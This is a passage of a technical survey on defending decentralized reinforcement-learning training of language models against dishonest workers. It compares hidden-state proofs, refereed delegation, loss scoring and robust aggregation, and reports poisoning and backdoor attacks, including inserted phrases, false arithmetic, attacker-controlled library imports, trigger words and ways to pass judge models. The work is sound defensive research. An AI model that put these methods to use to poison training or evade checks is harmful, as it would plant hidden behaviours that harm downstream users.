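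Workers narrow the speed gap between generating and checking by producing many completions in parallel, so that one read of the weights serves the whole batch. Checking is still much faster, by up to 100 times according to Jaghouar and colleagues, whose validators typically finished within a minute.

At every position, the forward pass produces a hidden state, the list of several thousand numbers it uses to compute the logits. It also produces the probability that the model assigns to the token that comes next in the rollout. Networks use the hidden states to test whether the worker ran the right model, and the probabilities to test whether that model is likely to have generated the rollout's tokens.

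### TOPLOC and its use in INTELLECT-2

A worker could prove that it ran the right model by sending its hidden states, but these are large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for 32 tokens take up 262 kilobytes. Two honest workers also rarely get identical hidden states, because computers round after each addition and different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, which changes the results slightly.

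TOPLOC deals with both problems by keeping only the largest numbers, which rounding affects least. After every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest entries of the last hidden state and finds a polynomial that maps each entry's position to its value. The proof consists of the polynomial's 128 two-byte coefficients and a two-byte number needed to decode the positions, for a total of 258 bytes.

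The validator runs its own forward pass and finds the 128 largest entries. It evaluates the worker's polynomial at their positions and compares the results with its own values. Computers store these numbers in two parts, an exponent for the rough size and a mantissa for the digits. TOPLOC rejects the proof if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

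Ong and colleagues found at most 28 mismatched exponents when honest workers used different GPUs and software. At least 67 differed when they secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they swapped in another model. The threshold of 38 separated honest from dishonest work without error. For a 13-billion-parameter model, a proof took 0.26 milliseconds per token to create and 81 milliseconds to validate. The same steps took 986 and 803 seconds with zkLLM, a cryptographic method.

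However, these tests used large changes. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and they found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. This matters more in reinforcement learning than in a chat service because consecutive checkpoints differ by only a small training step. TOPLOC may therefore be unable to tell whether a worker used the current checkpoint or a slightly older one.

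In INTELLECT-2, creating the proofs slowed workers by about 1 percent. Validators checked a random subset of the data, and the network penalized and expelled any worker whose file failed. If validators check one file in ten, a worker that submits 20 bad files has a 12 percent chance of escaping detection (0.9^20). That risk should discourage someone who wants to be paid for months, but it is less likely to stop an attacker who needs only a few bad files to get through and is willing to lose its deposit.

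Prime Intellect, which built TOPLOC, has published the most extensive figures on its use. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs produced 4 million samples, and that verifying a sample typically took 25 times less compute than generating it. The network penalized workers 37 times, which Prime Intellect divides by 4 million to report a false positive rate of 0.000925 percent. This assumes that every penalty fell on an honest worker, and it doesn't measure how many dishonest samples passed. The workers in SYNTHETIC-2 also used finished models to build a dataset, so the validators didn't have to deal with a changing policy or with attackers trying to influence it.

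### A valid proof for text the model didn't write

A hidden-state proof shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, because a model will compute hidden states for any text. A worker can write a completion by hand, run the assigned model over it once, and send a valid proof with it. This takes less compute than generating the completion with the model, since the worker uses the same fast forward pass as the validator.

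Templar Research found similar cheating in Grail's early deployment. Some workers generated text with a smaller model and used the assigned model only to produce the hidden states. Others changed the first few tokens of a completion to insert the answer or a shortcut to it. The model then continued from there without having to reason, and completions became much shorter.

To catch this, validators check the probabilities the assigned model gives to the worker's tokens. INTELLECT-2's validators looked for an unusual cluster of tokens with probabilities near zero, which is typical of text from a smaller model. They also required the token that ends a completion to have a probability above 0.1, so that a worker couldn't save money by stopping early.

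Grail's validators mainly use the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, the value that a tenth of the tokens fall below. In harder cases they also use the median. They compute these statistics for the whole completion and again for its beginning, where workers had hidden their changes. Such tests detect a different author well but are much weaker against a short insertion. Suppose an attacker replaces 20 tokens in a 1,000-token completion with very improbable ones. The 10th percentile, which is the 100th-lowest probability overall, is now the 80th-lowest among the 980 original tokens, so it may barely change. A line of code inserted in the middle of a long solution would probably pass.

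Honest sampling produces some improbable tokens, so validators can't reject every one. They can check the sampling itself if they control its randomness. One way to sample a token is to add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every logit and pick the token with the highest total. If the noise comes from a known seed, the validator can add the same noise to its own logits and check whether the same token has the highest total. A handwritten token would match only by luck. Prime Intellect added a check of this kind to TOPLOC for SYNTHETIC-2. *DiFR* (2025), which studies such checks, notes that the validator needs the model's weights, the exact sampling procedure and the same random seeds. An open network can meet these conditions because it publishes the weights and can prescribe the rest, although workers would lose some freedom to write faster software.

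### Grail checks the data after using it

Grail's proof is smaller than TOPLOC's. For each token position the validator challenges, the worker takes the 32 largest entries of the hidden state and sorts them by size into 16 buckets for positive numbers and 16 for negative ones. The worker then multiplies the bucket numbers by random coefficients and adds up the results. Templar Research calls this sum, which fits into four bytes, a sketch. The validator computes its own sketch and accepts the worker's if the two are close enough.

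A validator challenges 16 positions in a rollout. Templar Research calculates that a random guess would pass at one position with a probability of 0.16 percent and at all 16 with a probability of about 1 in 2^148, assuming that every possible sum is equally likely. But a sum of 32 random terms tends to be near zero, so an attacker's best guess is zero. Even if every entry fell into the highest bucket, this guess would pass about 1.3 percent of the time at one position, or about once in 2^100 attempts at all 16. Guessing is still hopeless, and attackers don't need to guess because they can compute a valid proof for handwritten text.

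Grail's timing gives attackers a better opportunity. Workers generate rollouts in one window of about six minutes, and in the next window the trainer uses them while validators are still checking them. The trainer takes rollouts only from workers with a good record, but a good record doesn't guarantee that the current batch was generated honestly. INTELLECT-2's trainer, by contrast, read only files that validators had accepted.

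A worker that fails Grail's hidden-state check is banned for about two hours, or 20 windows. The probability test is less reliable, so a worker is banned only if a significant share of its sampled rollouts fail it. Templar Research argues that cheating can affect only one window and reports that this didn't destabilize training. That argument is reasonable if the worry is a crash, but the trainer made about three updates per window, and a ban doesn't reverse them. Someone who wants to plant a behavior in the model could build up a good record, submit one poisoned batch, and accept the ban.

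The system trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 100 windows, and the model's accuracy on its training problems, with one attempt at each, rose from about 3 to 41 percent. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, reached 72.2 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for the original model with four worked examples in its prompt. On the harder MATH test, accuracy rose from 12.7 to 47.6 percent. A comparison run with fresh rollouts at every step gave similar results, which suggests that the delay did little harm. Each setup had only one published run, and Templar Research didn't measure how much cheating went undetected or how it affected the model.

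### Checking an update by repeating the work

A server can easily check whether an update arrived on time, has the right number of entries, and doesn't have an unusually large norm. Checking whether the numbers came from real rollouts is much harder. The direct way is to ask for the rollouts and recompute the gradient from them. The validator then has to check the rollouts as before and also run the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It then has the correct gradient and no longer needs the worker's.

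*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the validator's work by making workers check one another. Its method, refereed delegation, gives the same job to at least two workers. If the results agree, the network accepts them. If they differ, a referee finds the first point where they diverge and checks only that point. The referee can be a small computer, and it accepts the right result as long as at least one worker is honest.

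Suppose two workers each train for 1,000 steps and end up with different weights. Both have saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and send the referee a hash of each one, a short code that changes if any number in the checkpoint changes. The hashes match up to step 400 and differ at step 450. The workers repeat these 50 steps and send a hash for each, which narrows the dispute to step 423. They then send hashes for every operation within that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee computes the first disputed operation itself and rejects the worker whose result is wrong.

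Any rounding difference changes a hash. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two honest workers whose GPUs add in different orders would therefore end up in a dispute. Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at Gensyn, wrote RepOps, a software library that makes all machines add in the same order. It slowed the training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 67 percent on an A100, a datacenter GPU, and by 374 percent on the older T4. The published version handles only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per worker, whereas large runs usually use lower precision and many GPUs.

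Assigning every job to two workers also halves the network's output. The guarantee fails if the same attacker controls both workers, which is a real possibility in a network where anyone can register several times. In reinforcement learning, the job has to include generating the rollouts from fixed prompts and seeds, because if it covers only the gradient calculation, both workers can compute a correct gradient from poisoned text.

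### Scoring an update by what it does

A validator can also skip the question of where an update came from and test whether it improves the model. Gauntlet, which the developers of Templar built for pretraining, works this way. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, define a worker's score as

$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

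where θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the worker's pseudo-gradient, β for a small step size, and L for the model's error in predicting a sample of text D. If the error falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. The validator also compares the improvement on text assigned to this worker with the improvement on other text. A worker that trained on its assigned text should do better on it, while one that copied somebody else's update should show no difference.

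Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator turns them into a rating that builds up over time. In a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, validators scored five workers per round and combined the updates of the 15 with the best ratings, so at least ten of the 15 were included because of earlier results. Each update was first scaled to the same length so that no worker could dominate by sending large numbers. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behavior can still go undetected. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet again to pretrain a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the method works at a large scale, at least with the workers who took part.

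This kind of scoring takes much more compute in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a validator can check whether the model improved by running a forward pass over existing text. In reinforcement learning, the goal is a higher expected reward, and to measure it the validator has to generate new rollouts from the model before and after the update. Suppose an update raises the share of correct answers from 40.0 to 40.1 percent. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the validator needs about 1.9 million completions from each version. It could instead keep a set of its own scored rollouts and test whether the update makes the good ones more probable. That test takes only forward passes, but the validator has to generate new rollouts as the policy changes.

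Even a precise score covers only the behavior the test brings out, so a test on math problems would not detect a policy that has learned to import an attacker's library.

### Comparing an update with something trusted

Gauntlet also compares each worker's model with a trusted copy held by the validator. The worker sends two weights from every tensor (a block of numbers in the model), and the validator measures how far they are from its own. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each update moved a weight up or down by the learning rate, so dividing the average difference by the learning rate gives a rough count of the updates the worker has missed. A worker failed if this count was above three. Passing shows that the worker has recent weights, but not that it used them to compute its update.

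The server could also generate some rollouts, compute its own gradient, and reject updates that point in a different direction, but noise in honest gradients makes this difficult. In the earlier example with 20 workers, only a tenth of each honest update's length lay along the true gradient. The cosine similarity of two such updates, which measures how closely their directions agree, is therefore only 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. An attacker could compute an honest update and send 0.9 times that update plus 0.44 times a poisonous one. This mixture has the same length as an honest update, and its similarity to the server's gradient is 0.009 instead of 0.01. Honest updates could easily vary this much in similarity because they come from different rollouts.

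Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, use the past as their reference. They study pipeline-parallel training, in which each worker holds only a few layers of the model. Workers pass activations (the outputs of their layers) forward to the next group of layers, and pass gradients with respect to these activations back. Between the groups sit trusted verifier nodes, which keep a moving average of what goes through:

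$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar{h}_t$$

Here h̄ is the average of what the workers sent at step t, and β is 0.9 for activations, so a tenth of the moving average comes from the newest step. A verifier flags a worker whose output is too far from the moving average on any of four distance measures. It usually bans the worker after five violations, but does so immediately if the deviation is very large.

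In an experiment with 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious, SENTINEL worked well against corrupted activations. Workers that sent only zeros raised the model's error from 3.82 to 11.76, but with SENTINEL the error was 3.81. It also caught attackers who knew the method and drifted slowly toward a target. But it missed every worker that reversed the sign of its gradients or randomly flipped 1 to 30 percent of the signs, and the error rose to between 3.89 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that undetected attacks can only shift the final model by an amount proportional to the detection threshold. That limits general damage to training, but an attacker might still be able to plant a behavior within the limit.

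SENTINEL also doesn't check the step in which workers combine their weight gradients. It would protect a group of strangers running one large model together, but the group would still need another defense for the updates it sends.

| Check | What someone has to store | What someone has to recompute | Whom the network has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state proofs (Ong and colleagues, Templar Research) | Rollouts and a few bytes per token checked | One forward pass over each sampled rollout | Validators |
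| Refereed delegation (Arun and colleagues) | Checkpoints: a few hundred gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model with 20 per level of the search | The whole job at least once more, plus about 5 percent in a dispute | The referee and at least one worker per job |
| Scoring by loss (Lidin and colleagues) | Current weights, test data and ratings | Forward passes before and after each sampled update | Validators and their choice of test data |
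| Comparison of weights (also Gauntlet) | The validator's copy of the model | Nothing beyond keeping that copy current | Validators |
| Moving averages (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | Averages for each group of layers | Only distances, with no model computation | Verifiers, workers with the first and last layers, all workers during a warm-up, and then a majority in each group |

### Honest rollouts, selectively submitted

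A worker can influence training without faking anything by generating more completions than it needs and submitting only some of them, chosen by its own criteria. Each rollout passes every check because the prompt is correct, the reward is real, and the assigned model generated every token, but the submitted set is no longer a representative sample of the policy's outputs.

A worker that selects each submission from N completions can submit a given kind of completion at most N times as often as the policy produces it. Suppose the model uses a certain library in one of every 1,000 solutions. A worker that generates 80 solutions will find at least one with the library 7.7 percent of the time. If the submitted solutions earn positive advantages, training makes the library more common and therefore easier to find the next time. But a worker would almost never find a phrase that the model writes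 once in a billion completions.

The worker can also choose which successes to compare with which failures. A worker that submits long correct solutions alongside short wrong ones teaches the policy to write more, even though every reward is accurate. Grail's trainer might amplify some of these choices. It receives three to four times as many rollouts as it can use and prioritizes groups with more reward per token, so a worker that submits short correct solutions could get more than its share of the batch.

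Selecting which rollouts to submit costs a worker money in a network that pays per rollout. Grail makes a worker's pay proportional to the fourth power of its share of the rollouts, so a small worker that discards half of its output earns about a sixteenth as much. This deters workers motivated by pay, but an attacker with another goal can accept the loss.

Fixing the random seeds is a stronger defense, because the worker can then choose only whether to submit a completion. The network could penalize missing completions, but honest workers also lose their connections. Without fixed seeds, a validator has to compare whole collections of completions, for example by checking whether one worker's solutions are consistently longer than others' solutions to the same prompts. Refereed delegation doesn't stop workers from selecting rollouts for an update either unless it fixes the seeds, because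 a worker can correctly compute a gradient from rollouts it has selected.

An attacker who wants to teach the model something it would almost never write has to write the text themselves. Blagoev and colleagues study such attackers and test two defenses, a check on token probabilities and a judge model.

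## What happens when a malicious rollout earns full reward?

A reward function for math problems usually checks only the final answer, so a worker can write almost anything before the answer and earn a reward of 1. Blagoev and colleagues measured how much of this extra text other nodes' models learn. An attacker who wrote a quarter of the completions got honest nodes' models to repeat an inserted phrase almost every time, within about 40 training steps. Both defenses they tried stopped this attack, but neither stopped all four attacks they ran.

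The main experiments used four nodes, one of them malicious, and each node trained its own copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In every iteration, the nodes answered 32 prompts with 12 completions each, pooled all 384 completions, scored them, and made one update. Both α and ε were therefore 25 percent. The math problems came from GSM8K. For the coding task, a version of the model trained on code solved math problems by writing short Python programs. Each experiment ran for 100 iterations and used five random seeds.

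This network had no central trainer, but one that pooled the same completions would compute the same gradient. The results therefore also apply to central trainers whose checks let the poisoned rollouts through. They don't apply when one trusted party generates all the completions, which is why *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) leaves these attacks out of its study of centralized training.

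### One score for every token

GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage, so an inserted phrase such as "Hail to the Thief" is reinforced along with a correct answer. The model can even learn the phrase faster than the arithmetic. Correct solutions to different problems have few steps in common, so their gradients point in many directions, while the phrase is the same in all 96 of the attacker's completions, so its gradients add up. The phrase also starts out improbable, and improbable tokens get the largest gradients.

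When an honest model starts writing the phrase, its answers are about as likely to be right as before, so completions with the phrase earn as much as those without it. Correct completions that contain the phrase then reinforce it, and honest nodes begin to spread it to one another.

Scoring each token separately would solve this in principle. Blagoev and colleagues consider it impractical, because the scorer would already have to be good at the task and able to judge every token. Some systems reward intermediate steps, but these rewards are based on particular features of a solution and can still miss a stray sentence.

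### Four aims and their results

The attacker first tried to make honest models repeat a chosen phrase, and after about 40 iterations it appeared in almost 100 percent of their completions. Blagoev and colleagues chose the phrase because it was harmless and improbable, and they report that nearly any phrase would work.

The attacker's second aim was to teach the models that 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 equal 5. Its solutions contained this error but still ended in the right answer. Honest models then gave 5 in about 90 percent of these calculations, and some of the rest were wrong in other ways, such as 2 + 2 = 3. The models often carried the wrong number through to the final answer, so their accuracy on new problems involving these calculations fell sharply. The reward discouraged the error, but too weakly to remove it.

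The third attack was meant to make programs use a software library that the malicious node might control. It succeeded in just over half of the programs. This count excluded programs that imported the library without using it and programs that called functions the library didn't have. Importing a library in Python already runs code from it, so the share of programs that would have exposed a user was probably higher.

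The fourth attack, denial of service, makes a model more expensive to run by teaching it to write too much. Completions from honest participants' models more than doubled in length. The attacker only selected long, correct completions that the model had produced, and wrote nothing by hand here.

Withholding the correct answers from workers did little to stop attacks, since an attacker can generate several solutions and assume the most common answer is right. When Blagoev and colleagues tested this defense, attacks that inserted text and attacks that lengthened completions both worked about as well as before. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior also gave little protection, and it slowed honest learning.

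The attacks also worked on a 3-billion-parameter model, although most took longer. That model is still less than a tenth the size of INTELLECT-2. The attacks were sometimes visible in the honest models' training rewards, which dropped significantly during the code attack and slightly during the text attack. Blagoev and colleagues aren't sure why they dropped.

### Owning a group or sharing it

When Blagoev and colleagues reduced the attacker's share, the horizontal text attack, in which all nodes contribute to each group, stopped working once the share was very low. The vertical arithmetic attack, in which the attacker writes whole groups, was almost as successful as before.

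Their explanation is that an attacker who writes the whole group controls which completions the poisoned ones are compared with. Suppose the attacker writes a twelfth of the batch. In a horizontal network, it has one completion in each group of 12. That completion has a weight of 0.28 when the other 11 fail, 0.04 when nine of them succeed, and zero when they all do. In a vertical network, the same share gives the attacker two or three whole groups. It can decide how many completions fail, so it can keep the poison's weight in those groups at 0.50 until training ends, which averages 0.04 over all 32 groups.

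The horizontal attacker therefore starts with more influence and loses it as honest models improve, while the vertical attacker's influence stays the same. This explains why a vertical attack lasts longer, but not why a horizontal one would fail from the start.

Part of the difference may come from the attacks, since one curve shows inserted text and the other shows false arithmetic. Most honest completions never add 2 and 2, so few of them counteract the error, and a vertical attacker can pick prompts where the sum comes up. At 25 percent participation, Blagoev and colleagues ran the other three attacks in both kinds of network and got similar results, except that the denial-of-service attack worked much better in the horizontal one.

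A central trainer can stop workers from choosing their own prompts, as INTELLECT-2 did. But if one worker still writes every answer in a group, that worker controls what each answer is compared against. The trainer could prevent this by giving the same prompt to several workers and building each group from their answers.

### Checking every token

The first defense is a strict version of the probability checks described earlier. The models in these experiments chose each token from the 50 most probable ones, so an honest node can run its own copy of the model over a completion and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50. Grail's percentile test could miss a short insertion, but this check can catch one from a single improbable token.

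This check stopped the text and code attacks. It couldn't stop the denial-of-service attack, because the model had generated every token. It caught only about 20 percent of the completions with false arithmetic, according to Blagoev and colleagues' summary for Gensyn, because a small model often has "5" among its 50 most probable continuations of "2 + 2 =".

Other attacks of this kind could still pass the top-50 rule. Fifty options at every position allow many different sentences, and an attacker who knows the rule can look for a harmful one that satisfies it. Honest workers may also break the rule by accident, because rounding differences between GPUs can move a token from 50th place to 51st. If this happened to one token in 10,000, the check would reject about 10 percent of honest completions that are 1,000 tokens long. Reproducible arithmetic and public random seeds would allow an exact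 check, but Blagoev and colleagues didn't implement them.

The check also requires all nodes to run the same model. If nodes run different models, one model may assign a low probability to an honest completion from another.

### Asking another model

The second defense doesn't depend on which model wrote the completion. A judge model, in this case Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads the problem and the completion. It checks the calculations, looks for irrelevant or malicious material, writes a short criticism, and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the completion gets zero reward.

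Blagoev and colleagues tested several judges on 100 poisoned completions from each of two attacks, with four verdicts per completion. They also tested them on correct solutions from GSM8K. The figures are the shares that each judge accepted:

| Completions | 14B judge | 14B judge, no written criticism | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False arithmetic | 1.54% | 19.44% | 7.4% | 1.23% |
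| Inserted text | 3.75% | 86% | 38% | 37% |
| Honest solutions | 74.75% | 95% | 83.2% | 96% |

The 14B judge accepted very few poisoned solutions, but it also rejected a quarter of the honest ones. The honest solutions were the dataset's own, excluding those known to contain mistakes. The rejection rate could differ for a model's own completions, which are often messier.

Each wrong rejection marks a correct solution as a failure, so training pushes the model away from it. The 32B judge would wrongly reject far less of honest workers' output, but it accepted 37 percent of the completions with inserted text, often without mentioning the insertion in its criticism. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and overlook irrelevant additions. If a quarter of the correct completions contained inserted text, the poisoned share after filtering would be under 2 percent with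 the 14B judge and about 11 percent with the 32B judge.

In training, the 14B judge completely stopped the text attack, but the false arithmetic spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. This is probably because the judge also scores honest nodes' completions, so once the error became common, completions with it earned less reward than those without it.

The denial-of-service attack got past this defense too, because a long solution can be correct and relevant throughout. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a token limit suited to the task. Completions more than doubled in length even under the experiments' existing limit of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and answer together, so an effective limit would have to be close to the length of a normal answer.

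It's unclear how well the judge works on code. The paper reports that the judge stopped the code attack perfectly, but the summary for Gensyn says the defense didn't succeed on code because code is hard to assess. The acceptance rates cover only math, so they don't resolve the contradiction.

Judging also takes more compute. The probability check needs one fast forward pass, but a judge has to generate its criticism token by token, and this one had more than nine times as many parameters as the model being trained. Blagoev and colleagues tried using the model being trained as its own judge, which would have made a second model unnecessary. The model accepted everything, because training rewarded it only for its solutions and not for its verdicts.

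None of the attackers tried to get around the judge. The judge's weights are public, so an attacker could run the same model privately and submit only completions that pass. At an acceptance rate of 3.75 percent, the attacker would need about 27 attempts for each completion that passes, fewer than the 80 the denial-of-service attacker generated for each question. The judge's verdicts are partly random, so a completion that passed the private test could still fail once submitted. The attacker could also look for wording that passes more reliably.

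### Would discarding unusual rewards help?

Robust aggregation rules identify outliers, but Blagoev and colleagues argue against a network doing the same with rewards. They say that an unusual reward isn't a sign of an attack, and that early in training the model needs its few lucky successes to improve.

A single success in a group of 12 lies 3.32 standard deviations above the mean. A filter that removes rewards more than three standard deviations from the mean would discard it, leaving 11 equal rewards and nothing to learn from. If the model solves 5 percent of its attempts, 46 percent of groups contain at least one success, and about three-quarters of those contain exactly one, which the filter would discard.

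Meanwhile, most poisoned completions would pass the filter. Even if all the other completions fail, the rewards of a horizontal attacker with three of the 12 completions are only 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, and those of a vertical attacker who poisons half of a group are exactly one standard deviation above it. The filter would catch a poisoned completion only when it was the sole success in its group, where its reward is the same as that of an honest lucky success. Later in training, when most attempts succeed, failures become the outliers and poisoned completions have the same reward as the majority.

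The argument is weaker against a defense that checks each worker's success rate. In a horizontal network where everyone runs the same model on the same prompts, honest workers should have similar success rates. If the model solves 5 percent of its attempts, an honest worker would get about five successes in 96 completions, so 96 successes would be very suspicious. To avoid notice, an attacker would have to submit mostly failures and could poison only about five completions.

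Blagoev and colleagues didn't test such a check. It would become less useful as training progressed: at a success rate of 80 percent, an attacker could poison 77 of its 96 completions without standing out. The check also wouldn't work well if workers chose their own prompts, because a high success rate might only mean a worker had picked easy ones.

### Small lies in updates

Update submission has a similar weakness. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) presents an attack that exploits it, and calculates how far colluding workers can shift each number in an update without looking unusual.

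Suppose 24 of 50 workers are malicious and the server uses a median. The attackers need a majority of 26 values, so at least two honest values must lie even further out than theirs. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about two of the 26 will be more than 1.43 standard deviations above the mean. If the attackers all send a value at that point, they have a good chance of setting the median. Baruch and colleagues give 1.75 for this example, apparently because they count two workers out of all 50 instead of two out of the 26 honest ones. Their experiments used shifts of up to 1.5 standard deviations. The attackers can estimate the mean and the spread from their own workers' data, without seeing honest updates.

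The attack also works on Krum, which picks the vector closest to its neighbors. Suppose an update has d coordinates and honest updates vary independently in each, with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². If a malicious update equals the honest mean plus zσ in every coordinate, its squared distance from an honest update is about (1 + z²)dσ². For z = 0.2 that is 1.04dσ², so the malicious update is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to one another. Copies of the malicious update are also at distance zero from each other, which makes Krum even more likely to pick one.

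Baruch and colleagues tested a shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR10, with about a fifth of the workers corrupted. Without an attack, the model was 59.6 percent accurate. The attack reduced accuracy by 66 percent under Krum, by 45 percent under a trimmed mean, and by 52 percent under Bulyan, a rule that combines the two. Plain averaging reduced the loss to 28 percent because the honest updates diluted the shift.

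They also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case a small bright square. This is closer to what the attackers in *Hail to the Thief* wanted. With 24 percent of workers corrupted and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations, the model put 95.1 percent of images with the square into the attacker's class under Krum, and 80.7 percent under the trimmed mean. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 52.5 and 55.6 percent, respectively. Under plain averaging the backdoor worked on only 7.3 percent of images, but in another test with a larger shift, a similar backdoor was fully successful under averaging. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) cites this work as evidence that a robust rule alone doesn't guarantee robust training.

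More recent attacks do similar damage in reinforcement learning. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) presents an attack that changes the direction of the combined update instead of making it longer. It was tested with 30 workers, 30 percent of them malicious, on Cart Pole, a simple pole-balancing game. FedPG-BR, Fan and colleagues' robust method, earned a reward of 500 without the attack and 101.4 with it. When the attackers knew only their own updates, the reward was 242.6.

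Fang and colleagues defended against this by dividing the workers into five groups, each training its own policy, and having the policies vote on every action. This restored the reward to 500. Their proof covers at most two malicious workers in this setup, even when all five policies agree, so it doesn't explain why the defense worked against nine.

*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) attacks the same kind of defense with ten malicious workers among 30, two in each group. The attackers give each update the same length as the honest one they would have sent, and keep every coordinate within 0.85 standard deviations of its own past average. They push the policy toward a chosen action only when its choice of action is uncertain.

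On a simulated moon landing, the grouped policies scored between 174 and 219 points lower under attack than without it when using the three robust rules, and 80 points lower when using averaging. Without groups, the policy scored 434 points lower with the median but 57 points higher with averaging. Each figure is an average over only three runs, so small differences may be noise. On another task without groups, scores fell more with averaging than with any robust rule.

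These experiments show that small deviations can pass robust rules in reinforcement learning. But all the policies were far smaller than a language model, and the attackers in both studies wanted to reduce the reward, so the experiments don't show that an attacker could plant a phrase this way.

Where strangers also run parts of the model, an attacker can tamper with the computation. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* with a worker that held only a middle block of layers during supervised fine-tuning. The worker planted a trigger word that cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 80 to 6 percent.

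### No direct comparison of the two designs

No published experiment appears to test the same attacker against both designs in reinforcement learning. Such a test would train the same language model on the same tasks twice, with an attacker who has the same aim and controls the same share of workers, but sends rollouts in one run and updates in the other. Fang and colleagues come fairly close, since one of their attacks corrupts rollouts by making malicious workers act at random. But those workers still turn the rollouts into updates, so even this attack takes place under update submission.

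Closer comparisons exist in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that an attacker who could only change labels did almost as much damage to small image classifiers as the attack by Baruch and colleagues, even when the server used a median.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that arbitrary updates can do more harm than poisoned data by making a trained model more sensitive to individual training examples. They measure sensitivity by how much the model's error can change when one honest training example changes. A less sensitive model can be relied on to perform about as well on new data as on its training data. With f misbehaving workers out of n, poisoned data increases sensitivity in proportion to f/(n − f),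 while arbitrary updates increase it at least in proportion to √(f/(n − 2f)) once a third or more of the workers misbehave. With 49 misbehaving workers out of 100, the first expression is about 1 and the second about 5, before constant factors.

The proof assumes a convex loss, a particular robust aggregation rule, and data poisoners who can't change their datasets once training begins. But a worker in an open reinforcement learning network can write new rollouts for every version of the policy.

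## What has been proved about robustly combining workers' updates?

If fewer than half of the workers are malicious, a server can combine the workers' gradients so that reinforcement learning still converges. Researchers have proved this under several sets of assumptions. In their results, the error that malicious workers cause shrinks as each worker collects more rollouts, but not as more workers join if the malicious share stays the same. The assumptions fit small control problems better than language models. The proofs also cover only reward, so they don't rule out a policy that solves every problem but also repeats an attacker's phrase.

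### How FedPG-BR filters gradients

In each round of FedPG-BR, the algorithm by Fan and colleagues, K workers each send the server one vector. An honest worker's vector is the average gradient of B rollouts, and a malicious worker's can be anything.

The filter relies on an assumption about noise: the gradient from any single rollout lies within a distance σ of the true gradient. An average of such gradients does too, so two honest vectors are never more than 2σ apart. The server then takes four steps:

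1. It collects every vector that lies within 2σ of more than half of all K vectors.
2. It averages this collection and picks the member closest to the average as the center.
3. It discards every vector more than 2σ from the center.
4. It averages the rest.

Honest workers are in the majority, so all their vectors pass step 1, and a vector far from all of them fails. Fan and colleagues argue that the center lies within σ of the true gradient. A malicious vector that passes step 3 is at most 2σ from the center, so it is at most 3σ from the true gradient.

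The proof checks only one arrangement of the vectors, and others slightly exceed the limit. Let the true gradient be 0 and σ be 1, with seven honest workers at 1 and three malicious ones at 1.25, 3 and 3.25. Step 1 collects every vector except 3.25, and their average is 1.25. The malicious vector at 1.25 therefore becomes the center, and 3.25 survives because it is exactly 2 away. A limit of 5σ always holds, because at least one honest vector lies within 2σ of the center, which puts the center within 3σ of the true gradient, and every surviving vector lies within 2σ of the center. The larger limit probably changes only the constants in the results below.

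Averages of many rollouts are usually much closer together than 2σ, so the server first tries a tighter threshold:

$$2\sigma\sqrt{V/B}, \qquad V = 2\ln(2K/\delta)$$

Here δ is the accepted risk that some honest vector falls outside the expected range. With ten workers, 1,000 rollouts each and δ = 0.00002, V is 27.6 and the threshold is 0.33σ, about a sixth of 2σ. If fewer than (1 − α)K vectors remain, the filter must have discarded an honest one, and the server starts again with a threshold of 2σ. The server therefore needs an estimate of σ and an upper limit on α.

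The server then takes a series of small steps with the combined gradient. At each step, it generates a few rollouts of its own to correct for the change in the weights since the round began. It generates about B rollouts per round on average, as many as one worker. A later method, DecByzPG, works without a central server.

### Reading the theorem

Fan and colleagues prove that the weights the algorithm returns satisfy

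$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Psi\,(J^* - J_0)}{T B^{1/3}} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 K B} + \frac{96\,\alpha^2\sigma^2 V}{(1-\alpha)^2 B}$$

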